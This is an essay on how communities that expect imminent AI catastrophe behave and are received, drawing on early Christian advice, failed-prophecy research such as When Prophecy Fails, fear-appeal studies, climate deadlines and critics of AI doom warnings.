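In 2021, when a short timeline often meant twenty or thirty years, a blogger with several friends who believed in one looked up what church leaders had told the first Christians. *Biblical advice for people with short AI timelines* recommends telling the truth boldly, following common-sense morality and keeping one's day job. The blogger adds that this probably includes having a pension. The essay doesn't rule out a career in AI safety, since it accepts that a few early Christians worked full time for the mission with their community's support. When a reader asked whether the advice had been good without the benefit of hindsight, the author said it had and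 still followed it.

The advice about jobs comes from the third chapter of 2 Thessalonians. The letter complains that some church members are idle and meddle in other people's business. It reminds them that Paul worked night and day to avoid being a burden, and repeats his rule that anyone unwilling to work should not eat.

One blogger says the idle Christians in 2 Thessalonians had stopped working to prepare for the apocalypse. This is a common reading, but the letter gives no reason for their idleness. Readers infer this one from the previous chapter, which calms people who think the day of the Lord is at hand. Some scholars think the idlers were simply living off richer patrons.

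Although Paul sometimes told people to carry on as usual, in 1 Corinthians 7 he encourages them to make fewer new commitments while honouring the ones they already have. He writes that time is running out, and that unmarried people would do better to stay single, though marrying is no sin. He also tells Christians not to divorce an unbelieving husband or wife who is willing to stay.

Continuing to work is a sensible way to act when the date of the end is uncertain. People who keep working lose a few years of leisure if the end comes, but people who stop will need others' help if it doesn't. The Thessalonians who went on working had to feed the ones who had stopped.

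### Whether believers act as if they meant it

A probability of extinction changes the best plan less than one might think, though critics sometimes say that people who really expected extinction would behave far more strangely than most of them do. Suppose a worker divides her income between the present and her retirement, and each extra dollar matters less to her the more she already has. In the simplest such model, with logarithmic utility, she saves a share p/(1 + p) of her income, where p is the chance that she will live to need the money.

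If she is certain to live, she saves half. Hubinger's estimate of about a 10% chance of extinction would lower this to 47%, and a 50% chance of extinction would lower it to a third. She would save less than a tenth only if she thought her chance of living to retire was about 10% or lower. Some American retirement accounts let savers withdraw their own contributions at any time without a penalty, so even someone who expects the world to end by 2030 would lose little by using one. Soares's choice makes sense for someone who is nearly certain of extinction, but people who think it less likely can be sincere and still pay into a pension.

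Bets are also a fairly weak test of sincerity. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, which Yudkowsky must repay as $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky could not collect after the end of the world. Repaying double after thirteen years amounts to an interest rate of about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow at 3% above inflation, the bet was worth taking only if he thought the chance of the world ending was above about 27%. If he would otherwise have paid 5.5% or more, the bet was worth taking regardless of what he believed.

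Critics who say believers don't mean it also assume that drastic action would help. A person may expect AI to kill everyone and still think violence is wrong, or that it would turn the public against the people trying to prevent the disaster. Critics who call quiet believers insincere and hunger strikers fanatical leave no behaviour that could count in a believer's favour.

The charge is more serious against people who keep building the systems they fear. They usually reply that less careful developers would otherwise take the lead. This defense justifies them only if their safety work lowers the risk by more than their contribution to the race raises it. An employee can sincerely believe that it does, but one with a high salary also has a financial reason to believe it.

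### Critics inside the community

In July 2019, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, argued that people close to her own field had a motive to believe in short timelines. Her post *The AI Timelines Scam* describes an organization that expected AGI within about twenty years and kept many of its reasons secret, on the grounds that revealing them would help others build AGI sooner. This secrecy kept outsiders from checking the claim. Taylor argued that near dates attract money and talent and make secrecy look responsible, while people who doubt them risk losing influence. She thought social pressure could bias honest people this way without any deliberate fraud.

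Some readers objected to the word "scam". In *Against Lie Inflation*, which grew out of the argument about her post, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote that if honest but biased statements counted as lies, nearly everyone would be a liar. Incentives can also favour long timelines. Fear of ridicule may keep a researcher from naming a near date, and a company that wants to avoid regulation benefits if legislators think the danger is decades away.

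An incentive is a reason to trust an unsupported assertion less, but it isn't evidence about when AI will arrive. The twenty years in Taylor's example don't end until 2039, and several forecasters now expect something close to AGI much sooner. Her point about secrecy also applies to the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

Valentine, a writer on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the dangers of AI, argued in *Here's the exit* (2022) that thinking about AI doom had become like an addiction for some readers. He said their bodies were reacting as if to an emergency that would be over in minutes, and that the constant alarm distracted them from older pain. He advised them to calm down before considering what to do about AI.

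Some commenters recognized themselves in this. Others objected that Valentine was claiming to know strangers' minds, and that AI could be just as dangerous however people felt about it. The second objection is right, and Valentine offered no measurements to show how common the pattern was. But his advice doesn't depend on AI being safe. People still have time to sleep if the deadline is three years away, and exhausted people are unlikely to do good research or persuade a legislator.

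### The group in *When Prophecy Fails*

Outsiders often expect believers to become more fervent after a predicted date passes. That expectation comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who said that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her group in flying saucers.

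Festinger theorized that people feel uncomfortable when two of their beliefs conflict, a state he called cognitive dissonance. A believer whose prophecy has failed can remove the conflict by giving up the belief. But someone who has lost a job or a reputation for it may prefer to look for support, and every new recruit makes the belief seem more likely to be true. Festinger and his coauthors therefore predicted that failure would increase recruiting if the believers were deeply convinced, had done things that were hard to undo, and had one another's support. The prophecy also had to be specific enough to fail, and the believers had to recognize that it had failed.

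In the book's account, Martin's group avoided publicity until the saucers failed to come. Early on 21 December, she said she had received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members then began calling newspapers, and their leaders' faith was unshaken.

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compared this story with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines of the time. He found that the group had been recruiting for months. From April 1954 Martin received messages telling her to spread the news. In August her follower Charles Laughead, a doctor, sent her prediction to more than fifty editors and publishers. *When Prophecy Fails* says that apparently none of them printed it, but the magazine Roundhouse did in September.

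Some of Kelly's other examples are weaker. On 18 December Riecken noted "a great deal of proselytizing", but by then the saucers had already failed to arrive once when expected, so Festinger's team could treat the recruiting as a response to that failure. They can't explain the letters and messages from the spring and summer that way.

Kelly also shows that the book treats similar visits differently. In early December, Martin and another member spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots. On 18 December, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half. The book presents the first visit as part of a period with little recruiting, and the second as an example of the group's new energy.

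The researchers influenced what they were studying. They and their paid observers made up about a third of the membership, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*. Members called Riecken "Brother Henry" and thought he had a special spiritual role. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, and Laughead followed him. Riecken asked for help with his doubts, and Laughead answered with a passionate speech about having given up too much to stop believing. Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message saying the flood had been called off. She might have written something similar without him, but the group's response was no longer a reliable test of the theory.

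An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no sign of recruiting, and the group soon dissolved. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She later attracted new followers under the name Sister Thedra, and they compiled her teachings in 24 volumes. None of the volumes defends the 1954 prophecy. Kelly concludes that she had abandoned it, and alleges that the authors deliberately misled their readers.

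He found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian ever formally gave up the prophecy. Neither seems to have promoted it again, but that is weaker evidence that they abandoned it than a retraction would be. Laughead also suggested that perhaps the aliens had lifted the group's spirits rather than their bodies, which sounds more like reinterpreting the prophecy than giving it up.

The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting. Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general after the prophecy failed, which Gulyas thinks deserves more attention. Kelly answers in his paper that they already believed in aliens before the prophecy, so only continued belief in the flood and its cancellation would count as persistence. That standard is fair for testing the book's own claim but less useful for predicting what people do next, since someone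 can give up a predicted date and still devote the rest of their life to the same cause. Stone had already complained in *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) that scholars judged Festinger's work only by whether believers recruited.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* points out that, if Kelly is right, Festinger's team behaved as their own theory predicts, because their prediction failed and they campaigned successfully to spread it. But psychologists build careers on striking results, so the team had an ordinary motive for publishing that Martin's followers lacked. Gulyas thinks cognitive dissonance survives the criticism better than the book does. Psychologists have tested the theory mainly in laboratories, and those results don't depend on what happened in Martin's group.

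### Which groups survive a failed date

Scholars of religion doubted the claim about recruiting long before anyone opened Festinger's papers. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, recommended discarding it because later studies had not confirmed it. He thought groups survive instead by deciding that the event happened invisibly and by repairing their friendships through prayer, singing and mutual encouragement.

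Melton's main example of believers reinterpreting a failed prophecy is the Universal Link, a network of groups that began with an Englishman's visions. The groups expected a revelation "through the medium of nuclear evolution" by Christmas morning 1967. When nothing visible happened, one member explained that people had taken the words too literally. A year later she wrote that a great release of spiritual energy was under way. Another example is the Millerite Hiram Edson's claim that Christ had cleansed a sanctuary in heaven in October 1844. Melton points out that the idea came to Edson while he was on his way to comfort other disappointed believers, not to recruit new ones.

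Studies of other groups give varied results. Five of the six cases in the table come from Melton or from Kelly's review of attempts to repeat Festinger's finding. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) describes what later happened to one of these groups, a Bahá'í sect that entered fallout shelters in April 1980 and later set further dates. The sixth case, from *What Really Happens When Prophecy Fails*, is the Lubavitchers, Hasidic Jews, many of whom believed their leader was the Messiah.

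| Group | What failed to happen | Recruiting afterwards | The group afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorothy Martin's followers, 1954 | Flood and rescue by saucers | Disputed, but none visible by Christmas Day | Soon dissolved |
| Pentecostals who spent 42 days in shelters | Nuclear war | No sign of an increase | Said their faith was stronger |
| Universal Link, 1967 | A visible revelation | No noticeable increase | Still active a year later |
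| Bahá'í sect, 1980 | Nuclear war | Enthusiasm fell | Lost members, but set dates until 1995 |
| Jehovah's Witnesses, several dates | The end of the present world | Fell | Survived |
| Lubavitchers, 1994 | Their leader died without revealing himself as the Messiah | Stayed at the same high level | Survived |

None of these cases shows a clear rise in recruiting. Such a rise would be hard to detect, because a researcher has to arrive before the predicted date, establish that the group meets Festinger's conditions, and measure its recruiting before and after. Thompson and Oskamp (1974) found how hard this is when their own attempt broke down, as they report in *Difficulties in Replicating the Proselyting Effect in Doomsday Groups*.

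Kelly cites the Pentecostal group as one where a failed prediction did not lead to lasting conviction or recruiting. He is right about recruiting, but in Melton's account the 135 members came out of their shelters declaring victory and decided that God had been testing them. Their conviction lasted at least for the weeks they were observed.

Researchers also disagree about whether groups usually survive a failed prophecy. Dawson (1999), in *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists*, reviewed later studies of at least a dozen groups and concluded that many had survived, though he thought Festinger's team had overemphasized recruiting. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that the most common outcome is the end of the group. He found that two of the five groups Melton used as examples of survival had disintegrated immediately, one had lost a great many members, and nobody could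 verify what happened to another. One of the groups Dawson counted as a survivor was already defunct, according to the source Dawson had used.

Kelly also suspects survivorship bias, because groups that fall apart are harder to find. Suppose 100 groups predict the end and 80 of them dissolve. If scholars hear about three-quarters of the survivors but only one in twenty of the dissolved groups, they will study 15 survivors and 4 failures. About 79% of the groups they study will have survived, compared with 20% of all the groups.

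The Millerites show that it is also hard to decide what has survived a failed prediction, because a movement can lose most of its members and still grow large with new ones. Melton mocks Festinger's team for writing that the movement had virtually disappeared by 1845, when he says it has several million members today. He mainly means the Seventh-day Adventists, who accept Edson's interpretation. But they had only about 3,500 members when they organized as a church in 1863, and some of those had joined after 1844. If there were once 50,000 Millerites, as Melton estimates, at most 7% of them were in that church when it was organized. Many of the rest joined other Adventist groups or returned to their old churches.

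Melton and Kelly agree more than their titles suggest. Melton says groups survive failed predictions because a whole world view and a shared life also hold them together. Kelly finds that groups do better when they base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than when they base it on one person's revelations. Martin's followers shared many beliefs about aliens and the occult, but her flood prophecy depended on her own messages. Miller based his prophecy on the Bible, which his followers still trusted after 1844.

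### AI communities after a quiet 2027

If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, this history suggests that AI safety organizations would survive but lose some of their peripheral supporters. Their concern about misalignment doesn't depend on one date or one leader, and their forecasts use data that people outside the movement also accept. Melton and Kelly associate these features with survival. Survival wouldn't be evidence for or against the concern, because it would be likely whether or not the concern was correct.

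When the less convinced members of a group leave, the group might look more extreme even though nobody has changed their mind. Yudkowsky described this effect in a 2007 essay on the "evaporative cooling" of group beliefs. If half the members put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the other half at 80%, the average rises from 50% to 80% when the first half leaves. Yudkowsky used *When Prophecy Fails* as evidence, and the LessWrong discussion points out that Kelly's findings weaken this example. The arithmetic still holds, but there is now less reason to expect the effect to be common.

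Festinger's conditions don't fit most forecasters, because one missed date doesn't undeniably refute a probabilistic forecast. The AI Futures Project's forecasters are also used to changing their dates, and they publish their disagreements. The conditions may fit followers better. For example, a student might hear only "2027", leave university because of it, and live among people who did the same. That student would have a specific belief, a decision that is hard to reverse, and social support.

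Believers in AI extinction also have a reason to welcome being wrong. Miller's followers wept when Christ did not come, but people who fear AI hope the disaster never happens. That should make a failed prediction easier to admit, though some may still resist because they gave up a career for the belief or built their career on it.

An outsider could watch for the kind of reinterpretation that Melton describes. Forecasters might say in 2028 that the superhuman AI researcher had arrived on time inside a company that was keeping it secret, or that humanity had passed the point of no return without noticing. Either could be true, but a forecaster who says so should give others something they can eventually check, which Edson's claim about the heavenly sanctuary did not. For example, others could eventually check whether the company still needs its human researchers.

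Belief in a near end was tested on a small scale in 2025, when some forecasters moved their dates later and many people found the year's new models disappointing. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a post about interviews for MIT Technology Review, reports that people worried about AI still considered the work vitally urgent. One said that if AGI were possible even within thirty years, "We should have a lot of people working on this."

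The argument for starting long research projects never needed a date as near as 2027, so these people could consistently keep it when their timelines lengthened, though a critic could see this as a belief that no delay would change. But a thirty-year timeline gives much less reason than a two-year one to leave university without a degree, stop saving or go on hunger strike this month. If believers respond to evidence, those whose timelines lengthen should start paying into their pensions again, even if they don't change jobs.

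## How the public and critics respond to claims of urgency

Most people who hear that AI could kill everyone by 2030 don't belong to a community that believes it and haven't sacrificed anything for it. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how frightening messages affect ordinary audiences, though usually with threats like lung cancer and tooth decay. They have found that fear persuades people, and works better when the message also offers an action that people think will help.

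### Fear and something to do about it

A "fear appeal" is a message that describes the harm people face if they ignore its advice. In the 1990s the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a theory of how people respond to one. They first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them, and if it seems trivial or remote, they stop paying attention. If it seems real, they become afraid and consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, which researchers call "efficacy", they try to control the danger, for example by booking a medical test. Otherwise they try to control their fear, and may deny that the threat applies to them, avoid the subject, or decide that someone is trying to manipulate them.

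Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, combined the results of more than a hundred articles and concluded that strong fear appeals change behaviour most when efficacy is high and provoke the most defensive reactions when it is low. In the French version of their paper, *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004), the strength of the appeal had a correlation of 0.14 with attitudes, 0.11 with intentions and 0.15 with behaviour, but 0.20 with defensive reactions. All four are small, since a correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in behaviour.

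*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) analysed 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. On average, people who received the more frightening message ended up 0.29 standard deviations closer to its advice than people who received a milder message or none. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person who saw the more frightening message would be closer to its advice about 58% of the time. In the 71 samples where researchers also measured fear, the messages raised it by one standard deviation, so they frightened people much more than they persuaded them.

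Fear appeals worked better when they included an efficacy statement, which tells people what would help or that they can do it. In one study of smokers that Tannenbaum and colleagues list, a frightening message without such a statement had almost no effect on intentions (−0.01), while one with it had a large effect (0.81). But in an experiment on exercise, with only 40 women in each comparison, the message without an efficacy statement worked best. Across all the studies they collected, fear appeals without efficacy statements were weaker but did not backfire.

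That last finding counts against the common claim that frightening people about AI is bound to drive them into denial. But in the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (a difference of −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.34 to 0.24). If the same is true of warnings about AI, a speaker who has already told people that they may all die could gain little by saying it may happen sooner.

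But most of this evidence is about health, and the average participant was about 23 years old. A frightened smoker can quit, but nobody can personally stop a company from building superintelligence. An AI warning therefore has to persuade people to write to a legislator or support a treaty, and to believe this would make a difference.

Even in health, researchers often measure what people say they will do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in it, adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination. Some psychologists would rely much less on fear. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a 2014 review by Ruiter and colleagues, concludes that information about how to cope with a threat,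 and especially confidence in one's ability to do so, matters more than the threat.

### Whether a nearer date makes a difference

An early experiment tried to separate the effect of imminence from the effects of other parts of a warning. Chu (1966), in *Fear arousal, efficacy, and imminency*, had 1,204 schoolchildren hear different versions of a talk about roundworms and counted how many then wanted to take a drug against them. More children wanted it when the talk described the harm as greater or more likely, or the drug as more effective. When the drug sounded less effective, children tended to play down the danger. Chu's only conclusion about imminence was that its effects needed further study. Milder talks persuaded fewer children, but those they persuaded were harder to talk out of it afterwards.

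In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of their 2,440 American participants that experts expected AI to displace workers in many professions by 2026, and gave others a date of 2030 or 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to AI, but did not noticeably change when they expected job losses to happen or how much they supported measures such as retraining. The experiment was about work rather than extinction, and people may have different reasons for doubting a predicted date of extinction. It is still the most direct evidence here on the effect of a nearer date, and it gives little support to the hope that a nearer date alone will make people demand action.

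Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction makes people forget about the harm AI already does, as critics often say. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, each with a short summary. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

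The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, the perceived impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, it rose by 0.11 points, which could easily have been chance. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than catastrophe.

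Reading a few headlines once is a poor substitute for years of news coverage. The experiments also concern individuals, whereas critics worry about institutions as well. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the results weigh against the idea that the warnings simply distract readers, but points out that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A committee has limited time for hearings, so it can't take up two dangers as easily as a voter can worry about both. Hoes and Gilardi also varied the kind of danger but not its date, so their results can't show whether "within three years" distracts people more than "some day".

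Polls likewise suggest that many people accept the danger without making it their top priority. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 61% of Americans agreed that AI poses risks to humanity. In a survey of 2,000 American adults published in October 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. The Future of Life Institute, which commissioned the survey, campaigns for such a ban. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a survey statement, so these majorities are weak evidence of what people would sacrifice for slower AI development. Both polls also predate the warnings of September 2026, so they can't show the effect of those warnings.

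### What happens when a deadline passes

Climate campaigners have more experience than AI researchers with announcing deadlines. In August 2008 the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, began a campaign saying that a hundred months remained to avoid a possible tipping point. Nothing visible happened when that period ended in December 2016, but the campaign had set a deadline for action, which people can miss without noticing.

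In 2018 the UN's climate panel reported that, to limit warming to 1.5°C, the world would need to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. Newspapers and politicians turned this into "12 years to save the planet". *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), by Shinichiro Asayama and four colleagues, urged the panel to challenge the idea publicly. They feared that people would either dismiss the warning as a false alarm once the date had passed, or conclude that it was too late to do anything. A deadline could also make desperate measures, such as dimming sunlight, look like the only option left. The paper argued that these effects might happen but did not measure whether trust had fallen.

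Opponents can use a passed deadline to discredit a warning, as they did with a post by Greta Thunberg. In June 2018 she shared a scientist's reported warning that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years. In 2023, after she had deleted the post, her critics circulated it as a failed prediction that the world would end that year. The post gave a five-year deadline for ending fossil fuel use but no date for extinction. People could misread Hinton's "maybe a year" in the same way.

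Gloomy messages may also encourage easy actions more than ones that take effort. In a study published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and many colleagues tested eleven ways of encouraging climate action with about 59,000 people in 63 countries. A text about the dire consequences of warming increased people's willingness to share information on social media the most, but it reduced the effort they put into a tedious task that earned money for planting trees. The experiment tested gloomy messages rather than missed deadlines, so it supports only part of Asayama's worry.

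The best evidence that false alarms do harm comes from tornado warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. About three-quarters of tornado warnings were false alarms at the time, but taking shelter was still sensible, because half an hour in a basement is a small inconvenience and a tornado can kill. A long pause in AI development would be a far greater sacrifice, so people can reasonably ask for better evidence before they support one, though the possible loss from AI is also far larger.

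### What the critics deny

Critics who agree that AI extinction warnings are overblown can reject quite different parts of them. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract the premises behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. On extinction, optimistic and pessimistic guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and what causes what, and much less about values. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers the danger manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled forever, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do today. They disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. The guests of one podcast aren't a representative sample, but claims of imminence and urgency depend on these same two questions.

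Carissa Véliz denies that anyone can know the future. She told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses and that what people want influences what they expect, and she wrote on her website that the future is produced rather than predicted. She also thinks that paying so much attention to the forecasts makes the world more dangerous, because frightened people become paralysed or hand power to anyone who promises safety.

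People who give these warnings can accept the last point, since most of them are trying to prevent the future they fear. Ignorance is also a poor reason to wait. Véliz finds low estimates more plausible, but even one of these, a 0.38% chance of extinction this century, implies about 30 million expected deaths. A government would not ignore a new disease with that expected toll just because experts disagreed about it. But Véliz's worry about power would remain even if every forecast were right, and people who ask for emergency measures have to answer it separately.

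The column shows how a number can become more alarming as it spreads. It says a whistleblower at Anthropic forecast a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone by 2030, which combines Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's date. Neither of them made that forecast, so a reader who rejects it as absurd is not responding to what either of them said.

Other critics deny that the danger is new. The Indian Express' *AI can kill humanity in a decade?*, an editorial on Coxon's warning, says AI must "get in line" behind nuclear weapons, floods and melting glaciers. It argues that people have learned to live with one possible doomsday after another, like a smoker who knows the risk and lights another cigarette, though it doesn't claim that AI is safe. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* gives a longer history, from the 1930s belief that bombers would wipe out civilization to later fears of overpopulation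 and pollution.

That history is weaker evidence for complacency than it looks. Palladium explains that smog and toxic waste declined because engineers developed filters and scrubbers and wealthy countries made industry use them in the 1970s. People averted the predicted ruin partly by taking the problem seriously. An older danger is also no reason to ignore a newer one. If nuclear war and AI each had an independent 5% chance of destroying civilization, the chance that at least one would do so would be nearly 10%. The editorial does fit Witte's theory well as a description of how people feel, though. It imagines a reader who shrugs at the several threats it names, and it mentions nothing that a reader could do about any of them.

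A third charge is that the people giving the warnings have something to gain from them. According to Wennerberg, the technology critic Paris Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" and thinks it advertises the power of AI companies' products while drawing attention away from ordinary harms. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, adds that the largest companies can present themselves as the only ones competent to manage the danger, and so escape laws on competition and privacy.

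*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this charge into steps and questions each one. Investment and fear did rise together, but it is simpler to suppose that ChatGPT's success caused both than that fear caused investment. Even if the warnings increased investment, it wouldn't follow that anyone stopped working on present harms. The hype theory also doesn't easily explain why people such as Kokotajlo and Coxon risked or gave up equity when they left AI companies.

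But the charge is stronger against companies than against the people who leave them. A chief executive can sincerely fear a technology and also profit from the belief that it is extraordinarily powerful. A company's actions toward its own business are better evidence than its statements, so Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait is only weak evidence. As with Jessica Taylor's charge about short timelines, a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that the danger is unreal.

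Finally, some critics reject putting a possible future catastrophe ahead of present harms. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI already poses risks today. A committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the committee's view, asks whose livelihood is at stake when wealthy people in rich countries decide which danger matters most. It cites misinformation in Kenya, which did damage before today's language models existed.

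The philosopher Huw Price answers *Nature* in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), arguing that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Critics of longtermism, the view that the far future should count heavily in today's decisions, sometimes object that it sacrifices living people to imaginary descendants. That objection does not apply if the danger is close, because a catastrophe in 2032 would kill people who are alive today. Anyone who wants to put present people first therefore has to dispute the forecast date or probability.

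The objection that extinction warnings divert resources from existing harms still has some force when money and time are limited. A regulator with ten engineers can't assign all ten to both discrimination by hiring software and the risk of AI takeover. Some measures, such as protecting whistleblowers and making companies report accidents, help with both, but a temporary halt to training larger models would do nothing for someone whom an existing system has wrongly refused a loan.

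### Crying wolf

Some people who take the danger seriously also dislike forecasts that it is near. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told MIT Technology Review in late 2025 that aggressive timelines could lead to a "boy who cried wolf" moment. She expected that, if AGI did not arrive in 2027, people would say the forecasters had made fools of themselves and nobody should listen to them again. She thought this would be unfair to someone who had given AGI in 2027 only a 20% chance. She feared that people who worry about AI safety but never gave a near date would lose credibility too.

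Her worry is reasonable, because the public rarely tracks which expert said what. But if forecasters who give an event a 20% chance keep quiet to protect their reputations, nobody gets a warning in the one case in five where it happens. Forecasters can make speaking up less risky by stating the probability and the event first, which the title of *AI 2027* does not do.

Toner had already seen a small example of what she described. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and it disappointed many people who had expected a great leap. Two days later David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He reasoned that a rapid take-off would have put one company far ahead, but several had models of similar quality. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved.

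August 2025 was too early for that verdict. *AI 2027* was four months old and predicted that coding would be automated in early 2027, so one disappointing model could make it slightly less credible but could not refute it. Sacks's point about the race between companies was stronger, because a close race makes it less likely that one system will dominate the rest. But a close race is weak evidence about whether a group of closely matched systems would be safe.

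El Louadi made the sceptical case in more detail that November. He wrote that sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, nobody had seen an AI system keep improving itself without human direction, and that people had come up with every major advance. He also saw a sign of diminishing returns, because the industry's annual research spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while the yearly gain in scores on MMLU, a widely used test, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

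The comparison is misleading because MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%. As models approach that maximum, their gains have to shrink, however fast they are improving at harder work. El Louadi's claim about self-improvement has held up better, but only in the strict sense that no system has improved itself alone. A year later, METR judged that AI was causing most of the acceleration at Anthropic, though mainly by assisting human researchers, so he could no longer cite a lack of acceleration as evidence that the process had not begun.

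Critics kept objecting after the warnings and incidents of 2026, but several made different arguments. Naam and Hanson discussed how to interpret an acceleration that many sceptics had not expected. Khlaaf and Vermeer objected that nobody could test the step from capable AI to extinction. These are different people from the critics of 2025, so the change doesn't show that anyone was persuaded. But rebutting the claim that AI has stopped improving no longer answers the best criticism.

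### Why the warnings sound unconvincing

In November 2026 Alex Wennerberg asked why people who sincerely expect a catastrophe have so much trouble convincing others they mean it. He declined to judge whether they were right. The audience at a talk about Paris Marx's new book had laughed when he asked why activists who fear extinction and protesters who oppose data centres have so little to do with each other.

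Wennerberg objected partly to the tone of the warnings. He thought Hubinger had announced a possible end of humanity as though it were a fun fact about his colleagues, and he complained that Shlegeris had buried a 20% chance of personal disaster under careful qualifications. Joe Bernstein, a reporter at *The New York Times*, had wondered what goes on in the mind of someone who believes the apocalypse is near and responds with a long, precisely worded post. Wennerberg replied that AI safety researchers value composure and regard calm analysis as the serious response. He said he himself would be out of his mind with fear, and found the protesters who had chained themselves to OpenAI's gates easier to understand.

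He also suspected that some researchers secretly enjoy the drama. As evidence he cited the AI Futures Project's preferred future, in which people develop superintelligence slowly and hold an "End Of The World Party" in 2040 before switching it on. The group's scenario in which humanity never builds it gets a few short paragraphs. The brief treatment might reflect a preference for the more exciting story, or it might reflect the group's stated reason, that it considers a permanent ban unrealistic.

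A flat tone is weak evidence about what a person feels. Surgeons and air traffic controllers also speak calmly about events that could kill people, because panic would make them worse at their jobs. Listeners accept a surgeon's calm partly because they can see the surgeon acting to reduce the danger. Hubinger's post gave his readers a frightening probability and no advice, and he went on working for a company that builds the technology. Research on fear appeals suggests that his readers needed an effective action to take at least as much as they needed a more emotional messenger.

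Speakers can offer an action and still be precise. "There is a 10% chance that this kills everyone, and the Senate votes on an inspection bill on Thursday" is no more emotional than what Hubinger wrote, but it gives people an action and a deadline. No experiment described here has compared such a message with his, and its effect would depend on whether people believed the bill would pass and the inspections would work.

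### What officials did when told that time was short

In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No government imposed one. That May, leading researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It contained no date or specific request, and officials took it up quickly. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament in September. In October, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and in November, Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test advanced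 models.

Officials acted within months, but they chose measures that left companies free to continue. Much of what they did was also easy to undo. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. A month later, Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals work better for actions people take once than for ones they have to repeat. That finding is about individuals, but the same contrast appears here, since a government can hold a summit once but has to enforce a law every year.

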